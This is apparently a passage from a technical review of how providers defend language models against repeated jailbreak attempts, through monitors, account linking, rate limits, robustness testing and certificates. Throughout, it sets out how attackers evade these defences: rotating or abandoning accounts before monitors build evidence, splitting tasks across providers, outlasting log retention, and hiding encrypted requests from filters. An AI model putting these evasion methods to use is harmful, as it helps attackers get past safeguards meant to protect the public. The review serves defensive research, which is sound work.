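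### Raising the alarm at the right moment

A monitor can correctly flag a harmful conversation but do so too early or too late. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, compared 17 monitoring set-ups on about 6,200 agent transcripts. In each harmful transcript, they marked the stretch between the agent's first harmful commitment and the step that carried out the attacker's goal. They counted an alarm as well timed only if it fell within that stretch.

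When the researchers allowed false alarms on up to 10% of harmless conversations, most monitors flagged 78% to 96% of the split tasks. But even the best-timed monitor raised its first alarm within the marked stretch only half the time. Nearly all the badly timed alarms came too early, often during preparation that was harmless by itself. A provider that acted on these early alarms would stop many attacks, but it would also interrupt people before it had much evidence against them.

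With most monitor models, the better-designed set-ups also flagged 28% to 48% of conversations in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as errors because the agent did nothing harmful. But the flags could help catch retries, since the record of a retry pipeline consists mostly of refusals. A provider could add such a flag to the account's record without interrupting the conversation.

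### Following an account over many sessions

An attacker can clear a session's memory by starting a new session. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) gave nine models the steps of two harmful tasks in three ways. The attacks succeeded 18.7% of the time when one message contained all the steps, 26% when the steps came one by one in a single conversation, and 37.4% when each step had its own session.

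Their defence, Magnet, keeps a checklist for each account. Experts first list the components an attack requires, such as the parts of a phishing kit. After each session, a language model reads the replies and ticks every component the user obtained. Magnet flags the account when it has enough components of any one attack. Harmless sessions and repeated requests add no ticks, so an attacker can't push old evidence out of the record by flooding it.

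In a test with 336 cases, Magnet caught 75% of attacks, compared with 44.6% for a monitor that judged each session separately. About 95% of its alarms were correct, but that share would be lower in real use, because Isak and Dressman balanced the test set and real attackers are rare. If half of the test cases were attacks, Magnet's false-alarm rate was about 3.6%. At that rate, if 1,000 of a million accounts belonged to attackers, it would flag about 750 attackers and 36,000 honest users. A flag could therefore justify a closer look at an account, but not an automatic ban. Magnet also never unticks an item on its checklist, so a web developer's ordinary work could slowly tick off most of the components of a phishing kit.

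### The race between success and detection

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p and, independently, gets the account banned with probability d. With probability (1 − p) × (1 − d), neither happens and the attacker tries again. The race therefore ends on any given attempt with probability 1 − (1 − p) × (1 − d), which equals p + d − pd. If that attempt succeeded, the attacker has won, even if a ban follows, because the answer has already arrived. So:

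chance of success before a ban = p / (p + d − pd)

With a p of 0.1%:

| Chance of a ban per attempt (d) | Attacker's chance per account | Accounts needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.1% | about 7 |
| 5% | 2.0% | about 35 |
| 20% | 0.5% | about 139 |

An attacker facing a 5% chance of a ban on each attempt gets about 20 attempts per account, so 35 accounts provide roughly 690. That gives an even chance of success, just as it would without monitoring, because bans don't make any attempt less likely to succeed. The attacker only needs a new account about every 20 attempts. Thirty-five accounts cost $35 at a dollar each, but needing a different person's identity document for each one is a serious obstacle. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, whose stateful defence follows a single account, note that attackers may try to evade it by rotating accounts.

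A rate limit changes neither p nor d, but it makes the attacker wait or use more accounts at once. It matters most against attacks that need many attempts. In *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026) allowed Boundary Point Jailbreaking up to 250,000 queries per harmful request. At 1,000 queries a day, one account would need 250 days to use them all, while an attack that needs 100 attempts would finish on the first day.

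The formula assumes that d stays constant. With a stateful monitor, d usually starts near zero and rises as evidence accumulates, so an attacker can abandon each account before d gets high. If no account gets banned in its first ten attempts, 70 accounts with ten attempts each give the attacker an even chance of success without any bans.

The provider gains much more if a ban leads it to the attacker's other accounts. Let w be the attacker's chance of success with each account, and let g be the probability that a ban lets the provider shut the attacker out for good. If the attacker uses one account after another, the same reasoning gives an overall chance of success of w / (w + g − wg). If w is 2% and g is 10%, the attacker succeeds 17% of the time, even with an unlimited supply of accounts. If g is 50%, the attacker succeeds 4% of the time.

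### Linking accounts

A provider can link accounts using identifiers that are harder to acquire in bulk than usernames. Isak and Dressman suggest payment methods, devices and internet addresses. The provider can also look for accounts that send similar requests.

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built a monitor that groups similar requests as they arrive. An ordinary monitor first scores each request, then software groups requests with similar meanings, regardless of account. When a group contains enough suspicious requests, a language model reads them together. The language model is rarely needed, so about 99% of traffic has almost no delay.

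The researchers hid split cyberattacks in harmless traffic and counted an attack as caught if the monitor blocked any of its requests. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the monitor caught 81% to 87% of attacks and blocked 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. An ordinary monitor caught 75% of attacks and blocked a similar share of harmless conversations. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the monitor caught 66% of attacks and the ordinary monitor caught 55%, and each blocked 1.5% of harmless conversations. Attacks would probably be much rarer on a real service.

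Six testers then spent two months attacking the monitor. Its designers built it to catch split tasks, but it also caught ordinary jailbreaks because the testers kept reusing variants of the same attack from different accounts. A retry pipeline produces the same pattern of repeated variants.

Sabolić and colleagues tested the design against retry attacks. Their attackers learned only whether the defence had blocked each query, and an attack succeeded if a harmful request got through. Adding the grouping monitor to an ordinary filter cut the success rate of Boundary Point Jailbreaking from 77% to 0%, and that of PAIR from 80% to 9%. Once the monitor had blocked a group, it also blocked every further variant, so the attacker learned nothing more from retrying.

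That protection disappeared when the researchers adapted the attacks to the defence, and the attacks reached success rates of 97% to 100%. The monitor also blocked 3.5% of harmless requests, ten times as many as the ordinary filter, because blocking a group also blocks unrelated users who ask about similar things. The researchers showed that an attacker could deliberately raise that share by about five percentage points with only 250 queries, or 0.1% of the traffic.

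Pieces of a split task are harder to link because they may have little in common. In *TwinGate*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to group such pieces by their shared purpose, without account data. It detected 76% of harmful goals it had not seen in training and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. Simulated attackers who adapted to it succeeded 18% of the time.

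Four months later, Sun and colleagues got much less encouraging results from a stricter test, which pitted TwinGate and nine other policies against attackers with unlinkable accounts. The policies ranged from no defence to one given the true purpose of each request. When limited to blocking at most 1% of harmless requests for the same functions, none of them stopped the attacks. On unfamiliar kinds of task, at least 99% of attacks succeeded at the first attempt.

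As with single requests, reading a group of requests more carefully would not be enough, because one attacker's pieces can look exactly like requests from several strangers, even in timing and account details. Account history can help if honest people ask for these pieces from long-standing accounts and the attacker uses new ones, because the provider can then block new accounts without turning away many honest people. But an attacker who can retry will learn which kinds of account get through. To do better, the provider needs something from outside the requests, such as verified identities, a price on new accounts or control over how people use the answers.

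### Where joining the attempts is hard

No provider watches someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer, so d is zero in the race formula, and the attacker can keep trying until the budget runs out.

Spreading the work over several companies has a similar effect, because each company starts with no record of the attacker. If every company flags an account once it has obtained half the pieces of an attack, an attacker who gets two of six pieces from each of three companies is never flagged. Companies could pool their records, but more organisations would then hold information about what people ask.

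Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor as a surveillance mechanism, and how much it can detect depends on how much data it stores and for how long. If a provider deletes its logs after 30 days, an attacker can spread the work over three months so that the logs never contain all of it at once. A checklist like Magnet's would let the provider delete the conversations and keep only the ticked items, though the provider would still have a file on what each person has obtained.

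The most common difficulty is honest users who send many requests. In tests by Sabolić and colleagues, the ordinary filter wrongly blocked 0.35% of harmless requests. If such errors were independent, about half of honest accounts would have at least one request blocked after sending 200, a number a busy coding agent can soon reach. A provider that banned accounts after one block would lose many of its best customers.

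Banning an account after five blocks instead of one would cut the share of honest accounts banned within 200 requests from half to under 0.1%. But it would also help the attacker, who could keep trying on each account until the fifth block. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and a 5% chance of a block, the attacker's chance of success per account rises from 2% to about 9%, and the number of accounts needed for an even chance of success falls from 35 to seven.

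Real errors aren't independent, either. A coding agent that automatically resends a blocked request turns one mistake by the filter into several blocks. A security engineer or a toxicologist will also set off the filter far more often than the average user, and could lose an account even under the five-block rule.

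## What a robust refusal would have to guarantee

None of these defences stops every attacker, so a developer who calls a refusal robust has to say which attackers it withstands, and for how long. One way to define this is:

A refusal is robust if an attacker with stated knowledge and budget B, working under stated session rules, has a probability below ε of getting a usable harmful result.

The stated knowledge includes what the attacker knows about the defences, such as whether they can see a filter's scores. The session rules cover what the target remembers and how many accounts the attacker may use. The definition counts results instead of replies, so it also covers tasks that are split into parts.

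For example, a developer might claim that someone who knows how the filters work has less than a 1% chance of getting a working exploit with 20 accounts and 10,000 attempts. The developer also has to say whether the 1% applies to each harmful request or to the average over a list of requests. An average of 1% would allow one request in a hundred to succeed every time.

Researchers who study image classifiers often let the attacker change each pixel only slightly, as Rando and colleagues explain. Text has no comparable limit, because a harmful answer is a problem whatever the request looked like. A budget instead limits how long the attacker can keep trying.

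### How much testing the claim needs

Suppose that B is 10,000, ε is 1%, and attempts are independent with the same chance of success, p. The claim then holds only if p is below about one in a million. To check this, a tester can make n attempts and see whether any succeeds. If none does, the highest p that is still plausible at 95% confidence is given by:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, or roughly p = 3/n

Confirming that at most one attempt in a million succeeds takes about three million attempts without a success. If one attempt does succeed, the tester needs about 4.7 million in total. Anthropic's largest paid test of its filters had 695,000 attempts, less than a quarter of the three million needed.

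After 1,000 attempts without a success, the chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. In general, n failed attempts can't rule out a 95% chance of at least one success over the next n. To rule out a chance above 1%, the tester needs about 300 times as many attempts as the attacker.

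Attempts in an adaptive attack aren't independent, but the tester can treat a whole attack of 10,000 attempts as a single trial. If 299 such attacks all fail, the tester can be 95% confident that an attack's chance of success is below 1%. This also takes about three million attempts, but it needs no assumption about how the attempts within an attack affect one another. It does assume that the tested attacks resemble the ones the developer wants to stop, which may not be true of new methods.

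A verifier that wrongly flags 1% of safe replies would flag about 30,000 of the three million, and people would have to check them.

A tester who can see the model's probabilities for each word can search directly for unlikely harmful replies instead of sampling at random until they appear. *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (2025) tried this on Llama 3.1 8B. The search found jailbreaks at a rate of 12.5% when it kept to the most likely replies, and 31.25% when it included replies with relative likelihoods as low as one in 100 million. Random sampling would have needed too many attempts to be practical for finding many of these jailbreaks.

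No amount of testing can confirm that a refusal never fails, though one successful attempt to get past it disproves the claim. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) makes this point about claims that a program will never escape its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and concludes that "no stopping rule turns an attacker's silence into assurance of safety". The budget definition covers only a limited number of attempts, a weaker claim that tests can at least put a bound on.

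### The argument that refusals must fail in the end

A pessimist could argue as follows:

1. Attempts are cheap.
2. Every harmful request has some chance of success on each attempt.
3. The provider can't link the attempts.
4. The attacker's verifier recognises a success.
5. Therefore, an attacker who keeps trying will eventually get a usable result.

Repeated attempts are certain to succeed eventually only if the chance of success on each one doesn't shrink too fast. If that chance starts at 1% and halves after every failure, the attacker's total chance of success never exceeds 2%, even with unlimited attempts. A provider could make the chance fall this way by becoming stricter after each failed attempt, but only if it can link the attempts.

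Each kind of defence attacks a different premise:

| Premise | Defences that attack it | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts are cheap | Rate limits, identity checks, charges for new accounts | Pay, or find one reusable jailbreak and spread its cost over many requests |
| Every request has some chance of success | Refusal training, filters, removing dangerous knowledge from the model | Split the task, or ask another model |
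| The provider can't link the attempts | Records for each account, monitors that group similar requests | Succeed before the evidence builds up, or use accounts that seem unconnected |
| The verifier recognises a success | Decoys, not telling users when a filter has acted | Test the results, consult an expert, or ask for something that needs no test |

If any premise is false, the conclusion no longer follows, but the refusal may still be weak. For instance, linking an attacker's attempts doesn't help if the first one succeeds. Most defences only weaken a premise, but this can still be worthwhile because their effects multiply. At one cent per attempt and a 0.1% chance of success, a success costs the attacker $10 on average. If the price per attempt rises tenfold and the chance of success falls tenfold, the average rises to $1,000.

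When an attacker has downloaded a model, each attempt takes little compute, nobody links the attempts to each other, and further training can remove the refusals. Two obstacles remain: the model may lack the needed knowledge, and the attacker may not recognise a correct answer. Developers can try to remove dangerous knowledge, but success is hard to confirm because, as Rando and colleagues point out, a model may still contain information it no longer produces.

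### What the theorems rule out

Several theorems seem to support the pessimist. The best known comes from Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. It concerns behaviour that training makes rare but doesn't remove. They describe a model's output as a mixture:

P = α × P₋ + (1 − α) × P₊

Here P₋ is a badly behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of the bad component before the model has read anything. A language model continues text in a way that fits what came before. Each sentence typical of P₋ therefore gives that component more weight in what follows. Under the theorem's assumptions, a prompt of this length is enough to bring out the bad behaviour:

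number of sentences = (1/β) × [log(1/α) + log(1/δ) + log 4]

β measures how different the two components' sentences are, and δ is how closely the model's behaviour has to approach that of P₋. Wolf and colleagues estimate that β is between 5 and 20 for Llama models. If β is 10 and δ is 0.1, an α of one in a million takes about two sentences to overcome. An α of one in a billion takes less than one sentence more. If α were simply the chance of success per attempt, the same change would force an attacker who relies on repetition to make a thousand times as many attempts.

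If the developer generates n replies and shows only the best-behaved one, this changes little, because the term in brackets grows by only log n. With a β of 10, the attacker needs less than one extra sentence to overcome a choice of the best of 1,000 replies. Refusals earlier in a conversation help more, because the attacker has to outweigh this text, which is typical of P₊.

The theorem assumes that α is above zero, that the two components remain distinguishable however long the prompt gets, and that nothing inspects the prompt. A filter might well notice several sentences of bad behaviour. The experiments tested traits such as agreeableness on Llama 2 models, and a copy of the model trained to behave badly wrote the prompts. These experiments provide no evidence that a prompt can bring out accurate weapon instructions, which the model may not know.

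*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models, no prompt filter works if it runs much faster than the model. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a long computation to solve. The attacker encrypts a harmful request with the puzzle's solution as the key, then hides the encrypted request in the word choices of an innocent-looking prompt. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle and read the request, but the filter doesn't, so it can't tell the prompt from a harmless one.

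This proves that such models can exist, but the researchers had to design one to decode hidden requests, and they accept that its behaviour is contrived. They reply that contrived weaknesses have mattered before, as in 2016, when a thief used one to take more than $60 million from Ethereum, a cryptocurrency platform. The theorem also assumes that the filter has no access to the model's internals, so its result doesn't cover probes that read a model's activations.

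A related theorem covers filters that read the model's replies, even filters with more computing power than the model. Its proof, though, relies on a kind of harm that no efficient program can recognise. Ball and colleagues note that if harmful replies are easy to recognise, a filter is trivial to build. Instructions that an attacker can read and follow are presumably closer to this easy case, unless the model writes them in code.

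In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) argue that if training only lowers probabilities, every harmful reply that was possible before remains possible, and that a filter which can examine only a limited number of replies won't remove all the harmful ones. In their experiments, one filter generated several replies and chose the one that looked safest. With the largest model, the share of harmful results fell from 24% with one reply to 12% with 16 and 9% with 64.

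Dutt and colleagues read this as the rate levelling off above zero. But if the rate had kept falling at its earlier pace, it would have been about 8.5% at 64 replies, so it may instead be declining slowly. They used a keyword check to decide which replies were harmful, which makes small differences hard to interpret. They also say that their results don't show that alignment is impossible.

A proof that the chance of success is above zero does not show how large that chance is, and a refusal can still meet the budget definition if the chance is small enough.

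### Certificates and their conditions

Some defences come with a certificate, a mathematical guarantee that holds under stated conditions. According to *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025), the first formal certificate against jailbreaks belonged to SmoothLLM, a defence that randomly changes characters in a request and combines the model's responses. The certificate assumes that an attack always fails once a certain number of characters have changed. In tests, attacks became less successful gradually as more characters changed, so the paper instead assumes that they fail with at least a certain probability and derives a new guarantee. A request that stays readable after the changes may still work, as the altered requests in best-of-N jailbreaking did.

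*Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to certify filters made from general-purpose language models. Software writes different versions of the filter's instructions and tests each one on a separate set of attacks. It keeps a version only if there is 90% confidence that the filter misses no more than a chosen share of attacks, from 10% to 30%. Every certified filter stayed within its limit when tested on new examples.

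The certificate covers single attempts drawn at random from the same kinds of attack. Jawad and colleagues state that it doesn't apply to attackers who send many queries or adapt.

The researchers also tested one of the filters certified at 10% against best-of-N jailbreaking, which the guarantee doesn't cover. At most 7% of the attacks got through within 100 attempts, while 80% got past an uncertified filter within 40. This is encouraging, but the certified filter also blocked 42% of harmless inputs, and the attacks were prompt injections, not requests for harmful content.

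If a single filter catches all 22 attacks in a test, we can certify with 90% confidence that it misses less than 10% of attacks. Certifying a miss rate below one in a million with the same confidence would take about 2.3 million attacks, again with no misses.

### Cost and delay instead of impossibility

Security engineers rarely expect a system to be unbreakable, so they estimate its work factor, the effort an attacker needs to break it. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi et al., 2026) argues that developers of language models should do the same and aim to make attacks require more resources than realistic attackers have. A model that complies on the first attempt and one that complies on the tenth both have an attack success rate within ten attempts (ASR@10) of 100%, but the second takes much more work to break.

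The paper measures how much computation an attack needs to succeed on half of a list of harmful requests. A computation-heavy method that requires access to the model's internals needed 20 times as much computation against Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters as against the version with 0.5 billion. A lighter method that applies ready-made disguises needed only 2.8 times as much. An attacker can choose the lighter method, so the smaller increase is the better measure of the protection. Against the larger model, the lighter method took about 23 trillion operations, which a modern AI chip can do in under a second.

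Computation may also be the wrong thing to measure. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that outsiders can't calculate it exactly for closed models, and that two attacks using the same computation can send very different numbers of requests. The paper counts requests to the target instead, because they are easy to observe and because providers limit them and ban accounts for misuse. Neither measure includes the attacker's time and expertise, which may cost more than the computing.

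Delay can be valuable even if the attacker eventually succeeds. A refusal that holds for a month protects a program whose developers fix the flaw within a week.

Making attacks more expensive works best when each success does limited harm. If phishing emails become ten times as expensive to produce, criminals will probably send fewer of them. But even one success may be unacceptable if it helps someone build a weapon that could kill thousands of people. The attacker may be willing to pay any price, and can then share the answer with others for free. Building the weapon would still be difficult, but the refusal would no longer be an obstacle.

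The guarantee also has to be stricter when there are more attackers. To keep the chance that any of 100 independent attackers succeeds below 1%, each attacker's chance has to be about 0.01%. If each makes 10,000 attempts, confirming this would take about 300 million attempts without a success, instead of three million for a single attacker.

Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but they see little progress in the worst case, which matters more as models become more capable. They also warn that outsiders can't thoroughly test defences that are complicated and secret.

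### What an evaluation has to report

Readers can't compare two claims of robustness unless both come with at least the following:

- The budget, meaning how many replies the target could generate for each request and when the search stopped. Success rates at several budgets are better than one. On Llama 3.1 8B, He and colleagues found that tree search beat best-of-N by 60.5% to 43.5% with five replies, but lost by 91.5% to 96.0% with 100.
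- The memory on each side. This includes whether the attacker could see replies, scores or notices from a filter, whether the target or provider could see earlier attempts, and how many accounts the attacker had.
- The verifier, with its definition of success and its error rates. It should also be independent of the defence. Rando and colleagues note that a defence which rejects whatever the evaluation's own judge considers unsafe will get a perfect score by definition.
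- The cost in money, time and human effort, including any search for a reusable jailbreak. He and colleagues list calls to the attacker's own model separately from calls to the target.
- The share of harmless requests refused under exactly the same settings, both in ordinary use and in fields close to the harmful subject. Without this figure, a model that refuses everything looks perfect.

An attack's settings can matter as much as its budget. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) ran several versions of two kinds of attack on three models. The share of requests on which at least one version succeeded was 18 to 33 percentage points higher than the success rate of the best single version. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, one attack led another by 32 points, then trailed it by 50 after the researchers changed the number and arrangement of attempts.

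Testers who forecast results for a larger budget than they tested, for example with the Beta model of Feng and colleagues, should state their assumptions. Testers who find no successes should also publish an upper limit on the success rate instead of "0%". After 100 attempts without a success, that limit is still about 3%.
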